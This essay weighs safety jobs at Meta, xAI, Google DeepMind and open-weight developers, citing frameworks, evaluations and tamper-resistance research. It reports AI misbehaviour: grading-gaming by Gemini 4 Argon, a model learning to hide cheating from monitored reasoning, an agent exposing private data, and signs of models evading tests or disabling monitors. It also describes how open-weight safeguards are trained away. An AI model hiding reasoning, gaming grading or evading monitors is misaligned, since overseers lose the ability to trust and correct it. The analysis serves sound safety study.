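Some leaders deny catastrophic risk because they think the danger is imaginary or decades away. Others accept that the danger is real but spend little on it, perhaps because they think winning the race matters more or that no precaution would work. A safety hire may change a sceptic's mind by showing him that the company's model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A leader who is already alarmed would learn little from the same test, so she would do better to bring him a cheap precaution that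 she can show works.

### Meta since Yann LeCun

Meta's reputation for denying catastrophic risk comes largely from Yann LeCun, who was its chief AI scientist when 80,000 Hours revised its guide in 2024 and described him as a "vocal and prominent sceptic of AI safety". He has since left. Alexandr Wang, who founded the training-data company Scale AI, joined as Meta's first chief AI officer in June 2025 and leads its main AI group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Meta's *Alexandr Wang*.

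Meta had begun making safety promises while LeCun was still there. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges, and tied an early version of its safety framework to them. It announced the framework's current version in April 2026, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*.

Meta's new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, which it defines as people being unable to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, with no feasible way to regain that ability. It concentrates on two safeguards that would have to fail first, people's ability to judge a system before release and to monitor it afterwards, rather than trying to list every harm that could follow. The warning signs include a model that behaves differently when it notices a test, and one that disables its monitors.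 In a footnote, Meta assumes that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" once people lost control, so the company is not publicly denying the risk, whatever its leaders privately believe.

The framework rates models by how dangerous they would be without safeguards. A model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, and Meta promises to release such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". A model is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could do so, and development also has to wait for safeguards. Meta promises to protect the weights of both kinds of model from theft, but for critical models it promises this only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

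Wang oversees the whole process, and a director of alignment and risk works under him and runs the assessments. They decide together how dangerous a model is, and a release needs Wang's approval. Employees will be able to report breaches of the framework anonymously, but the reports will go to Wang and the director as well as to the company's internal governance staff. Wang is also supposed to give the director enough people, money and computing power to do state-of-the-art work, but outsiders can't check whether he does.

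Meta has applied the framework to its recent models. Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim that it had evaluated Muse Spark extensively before releasing it in April. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers the July update in more than 100 pages. Without safeguards, the updated model reached the high level for chemical and biological weapons, and Meta could not rule out that it also reached that level for cyberattacks. After adding safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower and released the model.

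The update also behaved much better than its predecessor. In one jailbreak test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 25.2% to 0.5%. In a test of whether AI agents act against their developers' wishes, the score fell from 47.7 to 1.1, where lower is better, although the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the comparison scored zero. Evidently, someone at Meta is doing safety work that reaches the product. But customers also want a model that resists manipulation, so these gains don't show what Meta would do if a safeguard would prevent a launch. The model also became better at recognising its own situation, with its score rising from 29.3 to 55.1, which makes good behaviour in tests somewhat harder to trust.

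Meta's next major release came with less evidence. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reports that Meta again could not rule out high risk from chemical and biological misuse before safeguards, and again judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. Meta said developers could use the model from the day of the announcement, while a full report with additional safety evaluations would be available "soon". In its framework, Meta promises a report "in a timely manner", which allows this delay, but outsiders can't use a report published after the launch to object beforehand.

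In November, staff raised concerns about Meta's personal agent, also called Muse, because it had taken actions nobody asked for. According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), they worried that it was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. These mishaps are far from catastrophic, but they suggest that a researcher who works on agent monitoring would have plenty to do at Meta, and colleagues who want the problem fixed.

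### xAI's alarmed leader and its missing team

Elon Musk has warned about AI for many years and founded xAI, which he said would be a safer alternative to OpenAI. His fear has not made him especially cautious. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would probably be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". In August 2026 he was still arguing that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could not follow his reasoning.

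xAI published a draft of its Risk Management Framework in February 2025 and promised an update within three months. The update took about six. In the meantime, xAI released Grok 4, which it presented as the best model in the world, apparently without testing it for dangerous capabilities.

Norman Mu, who led a safety team at xAI, credits the team with the company's first official framework, its first model cards (public reports on a model's abilities and risks) and several rounds of safety training. If this was the team of two or three people that The Washington Post described, it is the closest thing to a real test of Shlegeris's idea that a few worried employees can improve a careless company. The team got xAI to adopt safety measures it had lacked, but it did not prevent the scandal over sexualised images in January 2026, and it did not last.

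Mu left in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, did too. That week, two unnamed former employees criticized xAI's approach to safety to The Verge. One said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI," which MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026) took to mean that the team had in effect been dissolved. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, the other said that there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk saw safeguards as censorship and was deliberately making Grok less restricted. Two people are a small sample, and *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* notes that at least one of them had left before the latest wave of departures.

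Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety". According to MEXC, he argued that Tesla and SpaceX make the safest cars and rockets in the world without large separate safety departments, and he called such departments "fake" and a way to calm outsiders. He is partly right, since OpenAI also moved some of its risk specialists into the teams that build its systems. But unlike a rocket fault that causes an explosion, a chatbot's ability to help someone make a pathogen won't show up in ordinary work, so somebody has to test for it deliberately.

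Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer who now runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes Musk's part in this differently in a lawsuit. He claims that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba, Kim's supervisor, ignored those instructions. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). In October 2026, he told the New York City Council that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He said his boss had answered that working on safety was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway (Kang, *xAI Safety*, 2026).

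Kim made these claims in a lawsuit seeking damages. The companies did not immediately comment on it, and a SpaceX manager told the council that she did not know about his dismissal. If Kim is right, his supervisor fully accepted the risk and treated it as a reason to do nothing, so no evidence of danger would have persuaded the supervisor to act. The claims about Musk don't necessarily conflict either, because he might want tests for biological weapons and still resent limits on what a chatbot may say. In that case, a safety hire at xAI would get further with the tests than with the limits, provided that her own manager didn't block the work.

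Much of this evidence concerns managers who have since left xAI. All 11 co-founders whom Musk recruited had reportedly left by late March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026), and Musk said that xAI was "not built right the first time around". The company had also started recruiting more safety staff after the January scandal. Someone applying now would have different managers from Kim's, but Musk would still be in charge.

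### The argument for joining anyway

In July 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety, said xAI had done nothing about extreme risks beyond a poor, overdue draft framework. He called this "bad/shameful/blameworthy". He explained that he wrote less about xAI and Meta than about their competitors only because there is less to write about when a company does little on safety.

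He nevertheless thought it "great" for safety people to work at a company like this. His reasoning applies only to a company that is both very bad on safety and likely to be among the first to build very powerful AI. He added that such jobs suit certain kinds of people better than others, and that the same hope had failed for many safety staff at OpenAI. He can consistently blame a company's leaders for what they have done and still think a job there is valuable, because the job's value depends on what a newcomer could change.

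A commenter gave another reason to work at xAI at that time. The company seemed to have used as much computing time on Grok 4's reinforcement learning as on first training the model to predict text, which no other company had claimed to do. Grok 4 might therefore have been a new kind of model, and studying its safety might have been unusually valuable.

Stein-Perlman's second condition seems less likely to hold for xAI now than when he wrote. Like Meta, xAI has weaker models and less computing power than the leading companies. Anyone who accepts his argument has to believe that one of these two companies will catch up, or that a model can be extremely dangerous without being the first of its kind.

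80,000 Hours disagrees with him less than its rule of thumb suggests. The rule favours companies that acknowledge catastrophic risk and have teams to address it, but 80,000 Hours also thinks that people in some safety roles can reduce risk even if their employer is making the world more dangerous overall. It thinks a company's responsibility matters most for jobs whose value depends on the company's general direction, which are mostly jobs outside safety.

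The rule is also difficult to apply to these two companies. Meta now acknowledges the risk in writing and has teams working on it, so it passes both parts of the rule. Musk acknowledges the risk, but former staff said in February that his company's safety team was gone. A company can pass both parts by publishing a blog post and assigning a few people to work on the risk.

80,000 Hours gives a real reason for caution about these jobs. Someone who joins a company because it is careless will spend her days among people who think the danger is small, and may come to agree with them for social reasons rather than because of good arguments. The guide also advises against taking a job mainly in the hope of changing a company's culture. Stein-Perlman's advice therefore suits a person who has friends outside the company, could afford to quit, and has something useful to build even if nobody there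 changes their mind.

One critic rejected Stein-Perlman's way of judging xAI. The critic thought that safety frameworks were mostly powerless, and that it mattered more whether a company speaks openly about the danger and supports strong regulation. In the critic's view, Musk had historically spoken more openly than the heads of the other leading companies, although he seemed to have changed his mind about regulation. Stein-Perlman replied that most of a company's effect on catastrophic risk comes from how well it prepares before its models become dangerous, and that even a weak framework shows whether anyone there is thinking about misalignment.

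They traced their disagreement to whether any step a company might plausibly take could make it safe to build systems much smarter than people. The critic doubted that any could, except perhaps AI control. If the critic is right, most safety work would be nearly worthless at both Anthropic and xAI, and joining the careless company would gain nothing.

### Work that survives indifference

A company that is indifferent to catastrophic risk adopts few safety proposals on average, but its likelihood of adopting one varies a lot with how many resources the proposal requires and who besides the safety team benefits from it.

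| Work | What the company has to accept | Prospects under indifferent leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Inconvenience for its engineers | Fair, because theft would also hurt the company |
| Safeguards against misuse | Some refused requests | Good where misuse would cause scandals or lawsuits |
| Reviewing the logs of internal AI agents | Very little | Good |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Access to unreleased models and some computing power | Fair for the testing, poor for acting on the results |
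| Alignment research on the main models | Changes to training | Poor unless the product also improves |
| Proposals to delay or cancel a release | Lost sales and a worse place in the race | Very poor |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company accepts 60% of safety proposals that also help its business and 30% of those that would delay a release, while a careless one accepts 50% and 1%, respectively. As in the earlier comparison, the careful company has 200 safety staff and a 30% chance of building the decisive systems, and the careless one has 5 staff and a 5% chance. A hire who builds commercially useful safeguards would then do about 4.7 times as much good at the careless company, but one who argues for delays would do more than five times as much good at the careful one. The same person could therefore be right to accept one job at xAI and turn down another, depending on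 the work.

This calculation overstates the value of joining the careless company, because the company might have built a safeguard that helps its business without her. If it would have done so a year later, she deserves credit only for that year, or for building something better. Commercial pressure also favours protection against harms that people have already complained about, as xAI's hiring after the scandal over Grok's images suggests. A pandemic that hasn't happened yet creates less of this pressure because nobody is suing over it.

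Software that screens requests for malicious code protects a company from lawsuits and might also stop a catastrophic attack. In one of Meta's tests of cyber misuse, 2.8% of attempts succeeded against its own model, Muse Spark 1.1, compared with 32% to 43% against three competitors' models. Meta designed the test, so the comparison probably favours Muse Spark, but the result still makes it hard to argue that only companies known for caution build strong safeguards.

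80,000 Hours expects security work, unlike communications work, to do good at any company. Besides preventing theft, good security makes it harder for a dangerous model to copy itself elsewhere. It doesn't prevent harm that the company causes with its own model, and it doesn't help when the company publishes the model's weights. At Meta, the value of security work also depends on how much protection the company's leaders would consider "commercially practicable".

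Gathering evidence may be the safety work with the most lasting value, since the evidence can still be used after the job ends. Kim says he never got to give his presentation to xAI's leaders, but a year later, after losing his job, he described his concerns to a city council. A less senior engineer might not have found an audience. Evidence is also more useful where leaders doubt the risk than where they already fear it, so this work seems better suited to a company with sceptical leaders than to one run by Musk.

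### Lending the company a good name

A respected safety researcher may make a careless company look responsible, so regulators might trust it more and other researchers might feel more comfortable joining. Stein-Perlman's critic made a similar complaint about safety frameworks and test results, many of which the critic considered propaganda. On that view, xAI did less harm by publishing almost nothing than it would have by publishing a polished document with little substance. A researcher who spends her time writing such documents could make things worse even if everything in them is true.

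How much credibility a safety hire lends a company depends on who she is and what the company wants from her. A junior engineer lends almost none, but a famous researcher could lend a lot, especially to Meta, which advertises Muse Wonder as its "most aligned model to date". Musk dismisses safety departments as a show for outsiders, but his investors might value her reputation. *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Flag xAI's Safety Record as a Risk* reports that a group of former OpenAI employees warned people thinking of buying SpaceX shares that xAI's safety record was a material risk. Hiring a well-known safety researcher would be a convenient way for xAI to answer that warning.

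A safety researcher who joins such a company can limit how much her presence reassures people by publicly stating her disagreements with it. Others can then point to her statement when someone cites her presence as reassurance. This works less well on people who see only the announcement that she was hired. It also depends on how much criticism the company tolerates. Carlsmith published his concerns about Anthropic when he joined it, but Anthropic's leaders share many of his worries. Kim says that xAI fired him for raising his concerns internally.

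She can test that tolerance before she joins by showing her future manager the statement she intends to publish. If he asks her not to publish it, she has learned that the company wants to benefit from her reputation but doesn't want her to share her opinions publicly. If he agrees, she can still keep her name out of the company's publicity and choose work that would reduce the danger even if nobody outside the company knew she worked there.

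## Safety teams in large technology groups and in startups

A manager who welcomes criticism may still be unable to act on it. At Google DeepMind, managers answer to the head of an AI division, who answers to a parent company that also runs search, advertising and cloud businesses. Safety staff at Anthropic are nearer the top, because the executives who make the final decision on a release run only an AI company. But Anthropic depends on outsiders for money and computing power, and its shares now trade on the stock market.

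Distance from the top matters because any manager in between may fail to pass a warning on. If each manager passed on 80% of warnings, to use an invented figure, 64% of a researcher's warnings would get through two managers to the person who decides, but only 33% would get through five. A large parent company may make up for this because its other income lets it be more cautious. A six-month delay could endanger a startup that is losing billions of dollars, while Alphabet would still have its advertising revenue. Nobody has measured how much warnings suffer from passing through more managers, or how much a parent company's income increases caution.

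### Google's reorganisation

Google tightened its control of its AI division in August 2026. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the division's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and does not have the title of chief executive himself.

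Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. As chairman he can still put that view to Pichai, but he no longer runs the teams that build Gemini.

Google had commercial reasons for the change. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June launch target, and the company had lost a co-leader of Gemini to OpenAI and a Nobel laureate to Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) describes pressure for quick results under Kavukcuoglu and a shift of leadership from London to California. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had also been rallying staff, as he did after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). Someone who joins the safety staff now may have to ask for delays when the division's leaders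 think it is already behind schedule.

Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave Google DeepMind in early September and join Google's global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbyists. Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) reported that the team assesses the risks of Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

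Some employees feared that the planned move would make the team less independent and worse at spotting threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that the team might lose access. These fears came before the move, so they aren't evidence that it did harm. They are plausible, though, because evaluators need to test unfinished models, and those in another division may get them later.

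The move also has an advantage, which is that an evaluator outside Google DeepMind doesn't depend on someone who wants to launch Gemini for her promotion. But the global affairs organisation has its own reason to prefer good news, since part of its job is to make Google look responsible to governments. OpenAI did the opposite when it moved risk specialists into the teams that build its systems.

The reports mention only the responsibility team, so they give no evidence that Google DeepMind's alignment and interpretability researchers also moved. An applicant for a safety role at Google should ask which division the job belongs to and how early its staff can test new models.

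### Who can stop a release

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm if it had no safeguards. One covers models that help people with low or medium resources carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Google runs tests designed to give early warning that a model is approaching a level. If a model reaches one, Google's staff must write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts that risk.

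The framework's governance section doesn't name this function or its members. By contrast, OpenAI's framework gives the decision to the chief executive, and Meta's gives it to Alexandr Wang. In a responsibility update, Google (2026) described a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, but that was before the August reorganisation. An applicant can't tell from these documents who could stop the next Gemini model, or whether anyone from the safety teams has a vote.

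At Google, staff who worry about misuse have fewer grounds to object before a release, because the company requires safeguards against misuse only when it offers a model to outsiders. To keep developing the model, Google needs only adequate security for the weights, and it can call that security adequate if it matches what other developers provide for similar models.

When Google judges whether a release is acceptable, it can also consider that a competitor's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't promise to announce when it does this or to stay more protective than the competitor.

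Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives misalignment researchers more rules to draw on. The latest version added Tracked Capability Levels, which call for an assessment before a model is dangerous enough to reach a critical level. One of them applies when Google cannot rule out that a model's stealth and awareness of its situation could let it significantly undermine human control. Google must then assess the risk periodically, and both public releases and high-risk internal uses need approval. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new levels and the higher security standard for misuse risks as an improvement.

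Google's best-documented act of restraint came on September 30, when it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that only a limited group would get it. Google was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the decision was probably a sacrifice. Limiting access is a smaller sacrifice than stopping work, though, because the company can still use the model internally and learn from its first outside users. It is also unclear how much influence safety staff had on the decision, since executives may have wanted to avoid a scandal.

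### What Google published about Argon

Two weeks later Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), an account of the safety work on the model. Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit this, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the tests, including some by independent outsiders, in more than 90 pages. It also reports that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research but had not significantly sped it up from end to end. This matters because the framework recommends much stronger security once AI has substantially accelerated progress. Google assessed its own acceleration, whereas METR examined Anthropic's from outside.

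The result most useful to other companies came from a mistake in a small training run. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of cheating. In this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If cheating as a whole also rose by 26%, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled.

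In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. This suggests that the model learned from the penalty to stop mentioning shortcuts, but not to stop taking them. The evidence comes from a small run outside any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. But any developer can use the warning, so this is a good example of exportable research.

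A researcher who joins Google DeepMind may not be able to publish everything she finds. Safety researchers there have complained of trouble getting permission to publish. A new method that improved both safety and performance might face more resistance than a warning about a training mistake, which gives little help to competitors who want stronger models. Before joining, she could ask the team how long its last few papers waited for approval and whether the company blocked any.

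### The argument about influencing Google DeepMind

Mark Xu proposed that more safety researchers consider working at Google DeepMind, and credited the idea to Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher there. A member of DeepMind's alignment team agreed, arguing that every company building AGI needs good safety staff. Xu accepted that people there would face more politics and bureaucracy than at Anthropic and might get less research done. He thought this mattered most for people whose impact comes mainly from their own research, and he doubted that impact usually comes that way.

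His critics thought Google DeepMind was a poor place to have influence. One argued that people who want influence should choose Anthropic, because DeepMind is much larger and more bureaucratic and so harder to change. Another, who had spent at least tens of hours studying both companies' cultures and trying to influence them, considered DeepMind "too intractably far gone".

This second critic worried that an organisation can have an elaborate decision-making process and still just follow its incentives. The critic thought that Anthropic could overcome this problem, but that DeepMind seemed to have too few people who cared about the danger, spread among too many others. They wanted someone inside DeepMind to explain why this was wrong, but recognised that confidentiality might prevent Shah or Nanda from giving a convincing answer in public. Their silence is therefore weak evidence for either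 side.

A defender of Google DeepMind replied that people overlook its strengths. Hassabis had supported a "CERN for AI", a joint international project named after the European physics laboratory. The governance team, led by Allan Dafoe, had written about international coordination, on which Anthropic had said very little. DeepMind had also publicly engaged with arguments that AGI could be ruinous and descriptions of how this might happen. The defender conceded that Google ultimately controls DeepMind, so it was unclear how much these people's opinions counted. The defender had the impression that Google had been neutral on or opposed to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while Anthropic eventually decided that the bill's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

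Later events have helped both sides. The August reorganisation took daily control away from the leader whose views the defender had cited. But his proposal for an industry standards body (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*) has gained support. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch one by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Without government oversight, it would be much weaker than an international project. Still, a senior person at DeepMind seems able to move Google towards coordination when its competitors also want it.

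Another participant thought the pessimism about DeepMind's culture mattered for big corporate decisions but not for the value of alignment research. If DeepMind publishes a good method, other people can use it. A few more researchers there wouldn't solve the race between companies, but in this person's view they wouldn't make it worse either. The reply was that a job at DeepMind might be fine for someone with a good mentor and the freedom to choose good projects, but that Xu had been asking where a researcher would have the best effects beyond their own work.

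Both sides were relying mostly on impressions. Google's control of DeepMind and its failure to name the people who approve a release are documented, but the claim that DeepMind is impossible to change is one outsider's judgement. Someone who expects to do good by publishing methods can largely ignore that judgement, but someone who hopes to persuade executives to delay a launch should take it seriously.

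### How DeepMind approaches alignment

Rohin Shah has also disputed the claim that every company's safety plan is to have AI systems solve alignment for it, saying that this misdescribes Google DeepMind. He thinks of AI help with alignment research much as he thinks of hiring people, which nobody would describe as his safety plan. Hiring gets more work done but carries risks, such as choosing someone whose work only looks good.

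The approach DeepMind published in 2025 has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, partly by giving people better ways to oversee it. The second is to monitor the model and restrict its access, so that it does less harm if training fails. A critic objected that neither would be enough for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and pointed out that the paper left some of its risks for future work.

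Shah replied that both lines of defence could scale that far, though he expects surprises. He doesn't think a complete plan in advance makes sense. Instead, he forecasts capabilities and risks for some time ahead, works out how to address them, and repeats the process. The critic thought a large and important project should have a roadmap. Shah said that, in his experience, this was true of projects needing up to about 10 person-years of research, but not of large, complex ones.

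He accepts that safety methods will eventually have to work on systems able to take over, even though people will have tested them only on systems that can't. He thinks this jump is much smaller than the one from Gemini 3 to superintelligence, so he expects there to be time to learn along the way. If he is right, a researcher can do useful work at DeepMind without first solving the whole problem. But his approach needs time between noticing a danger and releasing the next model, and a division under pressure to catch up may have less of it.

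### Owned and rented computing power

Google designs its own AI chips and owns data centres, while Anthropic rents much of its computing power from companies that also compete with it. Amazon, which Xu feared might cut Anthropic off, now makes its own general AI models, but Anthropic does not rely on Amazon alone. In late 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips and buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, on top of what it was getting from Amazon.

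If Amazon or Google stopped supplying Anthropic, it would lose a very large customer and harm its own investment, since both own shares in the company. Either could still do so if it saw Anthropic as a serious enough threat, or it could give its own researchers priority when chips were scarce. Xu predicted this danger but had no example of it happening.

Computing bills may have a more immediate effect on safety. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $108 million a day. If a safety pause left a tenth of that capacity unused for two weeks, it would waste about $150 million. The company could move the chips to other work, so a short pause should cost less. A long delay to a new model would be more serious, because Anthropic would have to keep paying while it waited for the model's revenue.

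Google has an advantage here because it can rent spare chips to cloud customers, including Anthropic. But a safety researcher at Google DeepMind has to compete for those chips with the teams that train Gemini, the people who run Google's other products, and the cloud customers. Some of her colleagues have complained that they struggle to get resources, so working at the company that owns the chips may not give her access to more of them.

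Leaving a large group doesn't remove this dependence either. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August to help found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research. Nolan reported that Dean said working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest. But Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power.

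### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Microsoft and Amazon have the bureaucracy of a large group, but their own models are weaker than Google's, so someone who adds safeguards to those models is less likely to work on the decisive systems. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, but a safety researcher at Microsoft has no obvious way to use that stake to influence OpenAI's releases.

Security is an exception. When Anthropic trains a model in a supplier's data centre, the supplier's staff have to help protect the weights. A security engineer at Amazon might therefore reduce the risk of theft from a leading company without working there. Before accepting the job, she should check that it covers those machines, since most security work at such a large company has nothing to do with frontier models.

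xAI belongs to a larger group too, but its chain of command is short. Elon Musk runs both the AI business and its parent, SpaceX, so a safety researcher who persuades him doesn't have to worry that a more distant executive will overrule him. If she fails to persuade him, there is nobody above him for her to try. SpaceX's rocket business gives him another source of money if a model is late, and its government customers give him a reason to avoid a disaster. Both could make caution easier for xAI, but the company's safety record since the merger is too short to show whether they have.

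## Safety work at companies that release model weights

A company that has kept a model's weights private can still withdraw the model if it proves harmful, even if the company's chain of command is slow. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then returned to an earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. That August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people later downloaded more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two releases because OpenAI cannot recall the downloaded copies.

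Once a company releases a model's weights, it can no longer see how people use downloaded copies, screen their requests or repair faults. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, as a thief could with a stolen copy. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

Much of what safeguards staff do at Anthropic or OpenAI has no equivalent once a company releases a model's weights, so a safety hire at such a company has to do her work before the release. She can help choose the training data, test what a determined user could get from the model after retraining it, and argue about whether to release it.

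### Testing for the worst case

An attacker can change an open-weight model after its release, so evaluating only the version a company publishes isn't enough. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's staff therefore trained private copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Even these copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss seemed at most slightly more capable in biology.

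OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues say that their results contributed to the decision to release the model. Safety staff clearly had a part in that decision, but their findings were presumably what the company hoped for. The case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the altered model had reached High. OpenAI has since rated Astra Critical for cyber capabilities, so an open model nearly as capable as its best one would be much harder to clear.

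### Safeguards that survive further training

If a company releases a model's weights, the most useful safeguard is one that an attacker can't easily train away. The most encouraging result so far comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each, one on a full set of text and the others on versions with certain biology material removed. The strictest filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the main training text. A gentler version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

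The filtered models did poorly on questions about weapons-related biology, and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to train the filtered models on the missing material, but the models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (small adjustments to the weights) on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words). Defences added after a model's main training did more than ten times worse.

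Those other defences often look stronger in their developers' own papers. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied with harmful requests after tampering, and counted only attacks that left its general ability mostly intact. Every model, including five with extra defences, scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it.

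| Test | Model size (parameters) | Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology material removed from the training data | Resisted up to 10,000 steps |
| Casper and colleagues' review of outside tests | Various | Defences added after main training | Several hundred steps at best |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.6 to 8 billion | Training to refuse, sometimes with extra defences | Failed in all 21 models |
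| Hossain and colleagues, early tests | 32 and 70 billion | Training to refuse | Failed in both models |

Weak defences may still stop careless or casual attackers. When Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence against a deliberately weakened attack, one model's harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but the same defence did almost nothing against a full-strength attack.

Companies can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they train it on harmless text for an ordinary business purpose, and they often train open models this way. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding startup Cursor used a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI to help build its own coding agent. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models didn't regain the missing knowledge when trained further on unrelated text, so filtering would be more likely than refusals to survive in a product like Cursor's.

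Filtering has serious limits, though. A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies a document containing it, for example through a web search. A second defence reduced this problem, but none of the defences the researchers tried held up when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the documents. The researchers also used a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and their models were far smaller than the best open ones. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has about 400 times as many parameters as the models they tested.

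O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not very many, since an attacker who can manage 100 can probably manage more. They hope the difficulty of finding good training material will be a greater obstacle. The biology documents they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering protects best against attackers who have computing power but little expertise.

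How well filtering works also depends on the subject. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Hacking is particularly difficult because a model needs much of the same knowledge to find a flaw in a program as to fix it.

These results are a reason for a researcher to choose a job where she can influence the training data over one where she would train a finished model to refuse harmful requests. She would also have to join early, because the company chooses most of that data months before anyone discusses a release.

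### What Moonshot achieved with Kimi K3.1 Pro

Beijing-based Moonshot tried a version of this on a model close to the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much additional training. Moonshot made it available in its own apps on October 23, 2026, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by November 4.

Moonshot noticed that its model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared this version with a version trained with both, using its own test of recently disclosed flaws in real software.

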